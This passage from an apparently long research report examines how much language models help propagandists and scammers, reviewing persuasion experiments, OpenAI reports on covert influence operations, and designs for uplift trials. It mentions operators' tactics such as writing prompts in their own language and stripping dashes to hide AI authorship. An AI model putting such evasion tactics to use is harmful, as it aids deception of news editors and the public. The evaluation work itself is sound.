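| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3's articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3's articles, without the two that missed the point | 45.6% |
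| GPT-3's articles from an edited prompt | 46.4% |
| The best of GPT-3's articles from an edited prompt | 52.7% |

The original articles contained typos and grammatical errors, and only 52.4% of readers thought they were well written. The articles still raised agreement by 23 percentage points. Readers rated GPT-3's writing at least as highly, but its articles were slightly less persuasive on average.

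GPT-3's articles matched the originals once the researchers edited the prompt. They stated the main point in plain English and cleaned up the example articles, as a propagandist fluent in English could have done. Choosing the best of the three articles on each topic put GPT-3 ahead by 5.3 points.

The 52.7% figure is probably too high for a real campaign. Goldstein and colleagues used the survey results to pick the best articles, and some of those articles may have scored well partly by luck. A propagandist without a survey would have to guess which articles were best.

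The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of grammar either. No group read an original article with only its errors corrected, which would have tested polishing directly. GPT-3's articles also differed from the originals in their arguments and details, so weaker arguments could have offset a benefit from better language.

Wack and colleagues used largely the same measure of persuasion with articles from a single campaign, and also found no clear advantage for AI. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* describes another experiment, in which 697 people judged whether tweets were true. They recognised false tweets slightly more often when a person had written them than when GPT-3 had (scores of 0.92 and 0.89). All three experiments used GPT-3, so they don't show how persuasive current models can be.

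They also measured the effect of single texts, whereas campaigns often repeat one message from many accounts. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* notes that people are more likely to believe a claim they have seen before. A model can reword the claim for each account. Goldstein and colleagues expect such variation to make propaganda look more like the views of real people and harder to detect. If so, the gain from a language model would come from the variety of texts, even if no single text was more persuasive.

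### Operations that used ChatGPT

OpenAI's reports cover what propagandists asked for and how large an audience they found. The table below covers twelve operations from OpenAI's *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (2024) and its reports of February, June and August 2026. OpenAI rates most of the operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. An operation in category 1 stays on one platform, and one in category 2 is active on several but doesn't reach real communities. An operation in category 3 has spread to several communities on several platforms, and one in category 4 has reached mainstream media.

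| Operation, origin and year of report | Translation and correction | Other uses | Audience | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad Grammar, Russia, 2024 | None reported | Comments, code for posting them | Very few likes or replies | 1 |
| Doppelganger, Russia, 2024 | Translated Russian articles, corrected French ones | Comments in five languages, Facebook posts | Mostly downvotes on the site 9GAG | 2 |
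| Spamouflage, China, 2024 | Corrected grammar | Articles, comments, research, code | Little or no real engagement | 2 |
| IUVM, Iran, 2024 | Proofread English and French articles | Articles, headlines, website tags | 10 to 274 followers per social media account | 2 |
| Zero Zeno, Israel, 2024 | Edited content | Articles, comments, fake profiles | Little beyond its own accounts | 2 |
| Trolling Stone, several countries, 2026 | Translated Russian articles into Spanish | News articles, comments | A few hundred followers per page, some articles on Argentine news sites | 4, low end |
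| No Bell, Russia, 2026 | Revised articles | Long articles, social media posts | Up to about 3,000 followers per page, articles on African news sites | 4, low end |
| Fish Food, Russia, 2026 | Translated posts and a list of services | Comments, videos, campaign plans | 57 to over 150,000 views per tweet in one batch | 3, top end |
| "Cyber special operations", China, 2026 | Polished internal reports | Asked for a campaign plan, which ChatGPT refused | Mostly no engagement in the campaign OpenAI traced | Not rated |
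| Data Center Bandwagon and Tech and Tariffs, China, 2026 | Polished internal reports | Comments, images, code | Little or no engagement on most posts | 1 |
| Burke Institute, Russia, 2026 | None reported | Posts and replies, logos | Few views on most posts, 10,000 to 20,000 followers on Telegram channels | 3, low end |

Translation is a bigger part of this activity than the second column suggests. In several cases, operators wrote their prompts in Russian or Chinese and asked for comments in English, so they didn't need to request a translation. An evaluator who counts only requests to translate or proofread will miss this help. This help also goes beyond what Google Translate offered, because the operator didn't have to write the comment first.

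Some of the polishing was for internal documents. The person behind the "cyber special operations" account, whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement, asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on covert campaigns. Better wording in these reports may please superiors, but it doesn't make the campaigns more persuasive to voters.

Fluent comments did little for operations that had no audience. Some Spamouflage accounts mixed ChatGPT's comments with posts in unidiomatic English that a person had apparently written. Neither kind attracted many real readers, so comparing them can't show which works better on people who read them.

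A Chinese campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi provides a similar comparison. In October 2025 its operators launched a hashtag that meant "right-wing symbiont", and in November accounts began using a more idiomatic Japanese version. One YouTube channel posted the same video under both hashtags. By 28 November, none of the channel's videos had more than four views. The video with the later hashtag had been online for only ten days, but with so few views the better wording can't have mattered much.

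### Where the readers came from

The Fish Food operation had links to Rybar, a pro-Russian network with about 1.4 million subscribers to its main Telegram channel. The operation provided an accidental test that separates the quality of the text from the size of the audience. One of its users asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. The most-viewed tweet had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers. The least-viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers.

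The tweets came from the same model and prompt, so differences in fluency can hardly explain a gap of more than 2,600 to 1. OpenAI attributes it mainly to follower counts. Other factors may have contributed, since the larger account got about one view for every four followers and the smaller one about one for every 15.

Better text helps an account more if it already has readers. If the text persuaded an extra 5.3% of the people who saw it, the gap between the original propaganda and GPT-3's best articles, that would be three people at 57 views and almost 8,000 at 150,000 views. The real numbers would be much lower, because the survey respondents read whole articles and gave their opinions straight afterwards, while many people scroll past a tweet. But the same improvement would still persuade thousands of times as many people for the larger account.

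Fluent text may help propagandists most in articles for real news sites, because they can reach an existing audience if an editor accepts their work. The No Bell operation published articles under the name of "Dr Manuel Godsin", who supposedly held a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found his byline on 53 articles online but no credible evidence that he existed. Trolling Stone, which defended an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina, also got some of its articles onto regional news sites.

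An editor might have rejected these articles if they had been full of mistakes. But language can't have been much of an obstacle at every outlet, because one Ghanaian site published a garbled No Bell article. Somebody had garbled it by removing the dashes, apparently to hide that ChatGPT had written it. OpenAI could not confirm how the Argentine sites came to accept their articles. The practice extends beyond the accounts that OpenAI banned. Graphika's *Umbrae Ex Machina* describes a network of invented reporters, created by Russians, whose work appeared in English- and French-language African outlets.

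A researcher could measure how much fluency helped by submitting polished and unpolished versions of the same article to editors. Without such a test, these cases show at most that AI-written articles were good enough to get published.

### What the engagement figures can miss

As with scams, OpenAI can report only the operations it catches using its own products. The "cyber special operations" user claimed that colleagues ran Chinese open models such as DeepSeek and Qwen on their own machines. ChatGPT refused to help plan the campaign against Takaichi, but the campaign apparently went ahead without it. Operations that don't use ChatGPT could be better or worse than those OpenAI reports.

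Observers with other evidence also saw limited gains. Meta, which can see how accounts behave on Facebook and Instagram, said in 2024 that AI had not weakened its ability to disrupt covert operations, according to *OpenAI removes influence operations tied to Russia, China and Israel*. Graphika studied nine operations in 2025 and found that all had increasingly adopted AI for text, translation or other media but often used it badly, according to *Large online propaganda campaigns are flooding the internet with 'AI slop'* (NBC News, 2025).

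These observers, too, mostly see detected operations. If fluent text helps the best campaigns avoid detection, the known cases will make AI look less useful than it is.

Engagement figures can also be too high or too low. Typical Doppelganger posts on X had about 1,000 shares but no likes or replies, which suggested to OpenAI that fake accounts had shared them. Counts can be too low if a platform has removed the most successful accounts. The operators of the campaign against Takaichi reported losing almost 200 accounts in the first few days.

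Even accurate figures don't measure whether people changed their opinions. A tweet with 150,000 views may mostly reach people who already agree with it, while a comment with no likes may still affect someone who reads it. Small effects would be hard to detect in either case.

Low engagement is even weaker evidence that an operation failed when its aim is to intimidate. The "cyber special operations" reports describe sending abuse to Chinese dissidents, impersonating them and filing false complaints to get their accounts closed. According to the reports, some dissidents posted less or gave up. OpenAI could not verify all of these claims but thought they should be taken seriously.

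An insult or threat aimed at one dissident can do harm even if nobody else reads it, so a public count of likes wouldn't measure that harm. Translation might help an operator threaten someone whose language he doesn't speak. But a threat can frighten its target despite bad grammar, so an evaluator would still need to know whether the operator was limited by language or only by the time it takes to send more messages.

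## Which tools should the comparison group have?

Fraud records and engagement figures don't measure what the same attackers would have achieved without the chatbot. An experiment can estimate the chatbot's effect by randomly assigning people different tools and comparing what they achieve. The estimate depends on which tools the comparison group gets.

### Three groups and a ratio

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend at least three groups for any study of harmful uplift. In one, people do the task without AI but with the tools they would normally have, such as a search engine. In another, the AI model does the task by itself. In the third, people use the model. The main result is a ratio:

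U = performance of people with AI / performance of people alone

If writers with a grammar checker get replies to 12% of their messages and writers with a chatbot get replies to 15%, U is 15/12 = 1.25. The group without people shows whether the writer still raises the reply rate. If the model working alone also gets replies to 15% of its messages, an attacker can do without the writer and save the wages.

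When people alone achieve nothing, U's denominator is zero. Vaccaro and colleagues then set U to infinity and treat it as a sign of a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny. With translation, this warning depends heavily on the comparison group. Someone who knows no Portuguese and has no tools can't chat in it, so even the Google Translate of 2021 would have an infinite U. If the comparison group has that translator, the new chatbot's U becomes finite, perhaps close to 1. A zero can also occur by chance. A group that gets no replies to 26 messages could still have a true reply rate of up to about 11%.

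An experiment's *power* is its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. Heiding and colleagues aimed for the usual 80%, so they would miss such an effect one time in five. Vaccaro and colleagues want at least 95%, because they consider it worse to overlook a dangerous model than to raise a false alarm. That ranking is less obvious for translation than for weapons, since a false alarm could lead a developer to turn away many honest users.

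They would plan each study around the smallest uplift that matters for safety, and give a U of 5 as an example. That is much too high for fraud, where a rise in replies from 12% to 15% could mean a quarter more victims. A study planned to detect a fivefold rise, from 12% to 60%, needs only about 20 recipients per group. It would detect a rise to 15% about 6% of the time, hardly more often than it would produce a false positive.

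A developer who wants to claim that a model adds nothing needs a different calculation, because a small study can easily miss a real difference. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an equivalence test. The evaluator decides beforehand which differences are too small to matter, such as those under 3 percentage points, and claims equivalence only if the data rule out larger ones in both directions. Suppose 12% of recipients reply to each of two groups. With 100 recipients per group, the true difference could still be about 7.6 points in either direction, using the 90% interval that is standard for this test. With 2,000 per group, it could be about 1.7 points, which is within the 3-point limit, so the developer could claim equivalence.

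Vaccaro and colleagues list nine earlier evaluations of harmful tasks. All nine deal with hacking or with chemical, biological or similar weapons, so lessons for fraud and propaganda have to come from other fields.

### What went wrong in other trials

*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei et al., 2026) draws on interviews with 16 researchers who had run or were running uplift trials. Some of their comparison groups had only basic internet search, while others had human experts or alternative software. One interviewee expected more cheating than in a drug trial, because anyone can open a chatbot but patients in a control group usually can't get the drug.

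The model can also change during the trial. A researcher planning a cybersecurity study noticed that a model refused more requests after an update. And participants know whether they are using a chatbot, so their expectations may affect how hard they work.

Several of these problems appeared in the largest public trial of AI help with laboratory biology, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). For eight weeks, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Of those with access to AI models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. Participants could use two new models that came out during the trial, so the result reflects access to that summer's leading chatbots rather than the effect of any one model. Four of the 76 people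 in the internet group admitted that they occasionally used AI.

One criticism of the trial is that it denied the comparison group realistic tools. Participants could read online forums but not post on them, and they had no email or messaging. A determined novice would ask strangers on Reddit, or write to a professor with a plausible cover story. The comparison was fair in that the group with AI had the same limits, but a chatbot is probably more useful to people who have nobody else to ask, so the limits probably favoured the AI. The trial still found no significant uplift, so the criticism applies more to its design than to its result.

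A language trial that forbids writers to ask a bilingual friend or hire a translator would exaggerate what the chatbot adds, because romance-baiting crews already recruit people who speak the victims' language. The evaluator could instead give every writer the same small budget for human help and give only some of them the chatbot.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) suggests that giving the comparison group a single resource can remove the uplift from AI. Access to AI models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17% overall, but on one virology task the group without AI scored slightly higher (0.58 against 0.53). The researchers suspect this was because they had given everyone the key scientific paper, so nobody needed a chatbot to find it. A phishing trial might likewise find no uplift if it gave every writer a good English template. A real phisher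 can copy a genuine bank notice, so withholding the template could create uplift that doesn't exist outside the trial.

Successes were also too rare in the trial by Hong and colleagues, who had planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40%. At the actual rates, they had only a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success. Partial progress was more informative, and the group with AI was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Payments to scammers are rare too, so a phishing trial may have to count replies, but Herley argued that extra replies may come from people who would never pay.

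The closest parallel to polishing is a study of weapons planning by Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon and Nemesys Insights, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). In the study, 527 non-experts planned hypothetical attacks. Some used an AI model from the start, while others wrote a plan without it and revised the plan with it on a second day. For at least one type of weapon, the two kinds of help had significant effects in opposite directions, so we can't assume that results from a trial of messages written from scratch apply to polishing.

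In Gupta and colleagues' trial, no group revised its plans without the model, so some of the improvement on the second day may have come from having a second day. A polishing trial should include such a group. Gupta and colleagues also counted uplift as material only if it appeared both in plans written from scratch and in revisions. By that rule, a model that is excellent at polishing but poor at everything else would have no material uplift.

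Finally, some people now refuse to work without AI. In a study that began in August 2025, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, paid software developers to do some tasks with AI and others without it. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR concluded that its estimate of AI's benefit was probably too low, because those were the tasks where AI helped most. Writers who already use ChatGPT for everything they write might likewise avoid a trial that could give them only a grammar checker.

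### A trial with four groups

The design below is an illustration of how an evaluator could deal with most of these problems. The writers are people with basic English as a second language. They all draft the same set of messages without help, and then spend the same maximum time revising them. Chance decides what each writer may use for the revision:

- (a) nothing
- (b) a translator and grammar checker of the kind available in 2021
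- (c) an older open-weight model, which anyone can download
- (d) the new model.

Group (a) also revises its drafts, so the evaluator can separate the effect of the tools from that of a second attempt. The writers then use the same tools to chat live with English speakers, handling as many conversations at once as they can.

Google Translate and Grammarly now contain large language models, so group (b) would need older software, such as an archived version of the open-source translator OpenNMT, running on computers that can't reach a chatbot. The evaluator can run the model for group (c) on their own machines, where nobody else can update it. For group (d), the developer has to promise not to change the model during the trial.

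The evaluator measures how many recipients reply, how much each usable message costs, and how many conversations a writer handles per hour. Native speakers judge whether a message is usable without knowing which tools the writer had. Suppose writers earn $6 an hour. If a writer in group (b) needs six minutes per message, each message costs 60 cents. If three in four are usable, each usable message costs 80 cents. The other figures in this table are invented too.

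| Group | Recipients who reply | Cost per usable message | Conversations per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Nothing | 9% | $2.00 | 2 |
| (b) Translator and grammar checker | 12% | $0.80 | 5 |
| (c) Older open-weight model | 15% | $0.17 | 10 |
| (d) New model | 15% | $0.12 | 12 |

For replies, the new model's U is 1.67 against group (a), 1.25 against group (b) and 1 against group (c). All three are correct, and each of the four views depends on a different part of the table.

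| View | Comparison | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Count only what existing tools could not do | (d) with the better of (b) and (c), on replies | No uplift |
| Count lower cost and wider access | The same groups, on cost and conversations | Usable messages cost about 30% less, and writers handle 20% more conversations |
| Use a fixed baseline and a running total | (c) and (d) with (b), on all three measures | 3 more replies per 100 messages since 2021, all of which the older model already achieved |
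| Fluent writing seldom limits attackers | All four groups, on replies and on what follows them | Replies rise from 9% to 15%, but the table doesn't show whether harm rises |

In the first row, the evaluator has to judge whether attackers would use the older model. If they wouldn't know how to run it, the right comparison is with group (b), and there is an uplift. This is the same choice between a post-AI and a pre-AI baseline, but the trial lets readers see the results for both baselines.

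The evaluator should also count how many writers in each group produce at least one usable message, because average scores can obscure an increase in the number of people able to do the work. If 40% of the writers do so with the old software and 95% with the new model, the model has made the work possible for many people who could not do it before.

Testing the fourth view takes an extra step, because not everyone who replies would pay. The writers could ask everyone who replies for a small, harmless favour, such as filling in a short form. If polishing brings more replies but no more completed favours per hour of work, that supports Herley's model. Such a trial can't test whether a shortage of mule accounts would cancel the gain.

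The design lacks a group in which the model works alone. The evaluator can add one with little extra work by having the new model revise the same drafts and sending the results without a writer checking them.

### How many recipients the trial needs

The number of recipients depends mostly on how small a difference the evaluator wants to detect. For two reply rates p₁ and p₂, a standard approximation for the number in each group is

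n = (1.96 + z)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and z is 0.84 for 80% power or 1.645 for 95% power. Heiding and colleagues' click rates for the generic scam and the AI's emails, 12% and 54%, are so far apart that a tiny trial can separate them. For 12% and 15%, the calculation at 80% power is

n = 7.85 × (0.1056 + 0.1275) / 0.0009 ≈ 2,030

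| Rates to separate | Recipients per group, 80% power | Recipients per group, 95% power |
|---|---|---|
| 12% and 54% | 16 | 27 |
| 12% and 15% | about 2,030 | about 3,370 |

The first row is typical of a comparison between a tailored email and ordinary spam. The second is closer to what an evaluator should expect when comparing two versions of the same message, one corrected by a grammar checker and one polished by a chatbot. Four groups at 95% power would need almost 13,500 recipients. That is a large sample, but *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* had 7,700 participants. Four groups of 1,925 would give about 78% power to detect a difference between 12% and 15%.

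These figures assume that every recipient's response is independent of the others, and that is wrong when one writer sends many messages. A charming writer gets more replies with any tool. The usual correction multiplies the number of recipients by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of recipients per writer and ρ measures how similar the responses to one writer are, from 0 to 1. With 20 recipients per writer and a ρ of 0.05 (an assumption), the multiplier is 1.95. Each group then needs about 6,570 recipients and 329 writers for 95% power, and the whole trial needs more than 26,000 recipients.

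Adding recipients can't make up for too few writers. At the same ρ, 50 writers in a group provide no more information than 50 / 0.05 = 1,000 independent recipients, even if they write to a million people. Heiding and colleagues' expert group is an extreme case, because everyone in it got the same email. Its click rate is good evidence about that email but much weaker evidence about what experts can usually do.

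An evaluator could recruit fewer writers by having each one use all four sets of tools, so that every writer serves as their own comparison. But a writer who has seen how the new model phrases a request may copy that phrasing later when working with the grammar checker. Using different messages for each set of tools and varying the order of the sets would reduce this problem but not remove it.

### Testing without victims

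Goldstein and Sastry (2024) point out in *The PPOu Framework* that the most informative field experiment would give the AI system to real propagandists, which would be unethical. They suggest adding a test of AI-written phishing to the training that companies already run. Employees in this training receive fake phishing emails anyway, so randomly varying the wording adds little risk, and a large employer could supply thousands of recipients. The results would apply best to trained office workers, and if the company lets its own training messages through its spam filters, they wouldn't show whether the emails can get past those filters.

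Some deception is hard to avoid. Heiding and colleagues hid the phishing from their participants because a warning would have made them suspicious. A university ethics board reviewed the plan beforehand, and the researchers explained everything to participants afterwards. *Engineered Persuasion* instead asked people what they would do with a message they knew was simulated. That is easier to justify, but someone looking for a fake reads more carefully than a busy bookkeeper would.

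For the live chats, the evaluator needs a *proxy task*, which is harmless but requires the same skills as the harmful one. Gressel and colleagues limited their week of conversations to platonic ones and told the volunteers at the end that one partner had been an AI. A shorter trial could use role play, like the one in which a landlord and tenant had to agree on a meeting time using Google Translate. Success is easy to score, though agreeing on a time is much easier than winning a stranger's trust.

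Vaccaro and colleagues want evidence that results on a proxy task predict results on the real task. They propose describing tasks by features such as the expertise and time they require, then checking whether uplift on one task predicts uplift on similar ones. They recommend a minimum correlation of only 0.25, which would explain about 6% of the variation between tasks, so a proxy that barely passed would only weakly support a decision about releasing a model.

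The writers also stand in for real scammers. Students paid by the hour have less reason to try hard than a scammer who keeps what he steals. A bonus for each reply would narrow this gap, but Paskov and colleagues note that strong incentives can also tempt the comparison group to cheat. The evaluator would have to combine the bonus with locked-down computers, and could let writers admit to using a chatbot without losing their pay.

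### How long the result stays useful

A trial like this takes months, and newer models may be out by the time it ends. Heiding and colleagues first published their click rates in December 2024. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), reported the same rates 18 months later. METR's results changed direction in less time. In early 2025, experienced developers took 19% longer with AI. When some of them took part in a later study, METR estimated that AI made them 18% faster, although the uncertainty range was from 38% faster to 9% slower.

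Even an unchanged model can produce different results later. People get better at using chatbots, and *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) warns that a change in the user interface can raise or lower uplift. If recipients come to distrust flawless prose, polishing may also bring in fewer replies than it did during the trial.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest forecasting the uplift of new models from their scores on standard tests, and repeating the human trial only when the forecast passes a set threshold. This approach suits language well because fluency is easy to rate. The four-group trial would show how closely native speakers' ratings of a message predict replies. When the next model came out, the evaluator could have it revise the stored drafts, ask native speakers to rate the results, and estimate the reply rate within days. The ratings would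 be little help in predicting conversations per hour, which depend more on speed and automation than on how well each sentence reads.

When a full repeat is necessary, the evaluator should replace the model in group (c) with whatever attackers can download by then, but keep the same software in group (b). One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed compared a moving baseline to a frog in slowly heating water, because nobody notices how far capabilities have risen. Keeping that software the same prevents this. The evaluator still has to run group (b) again each time, because recipients may have become more wary since its old reply rate was measured.
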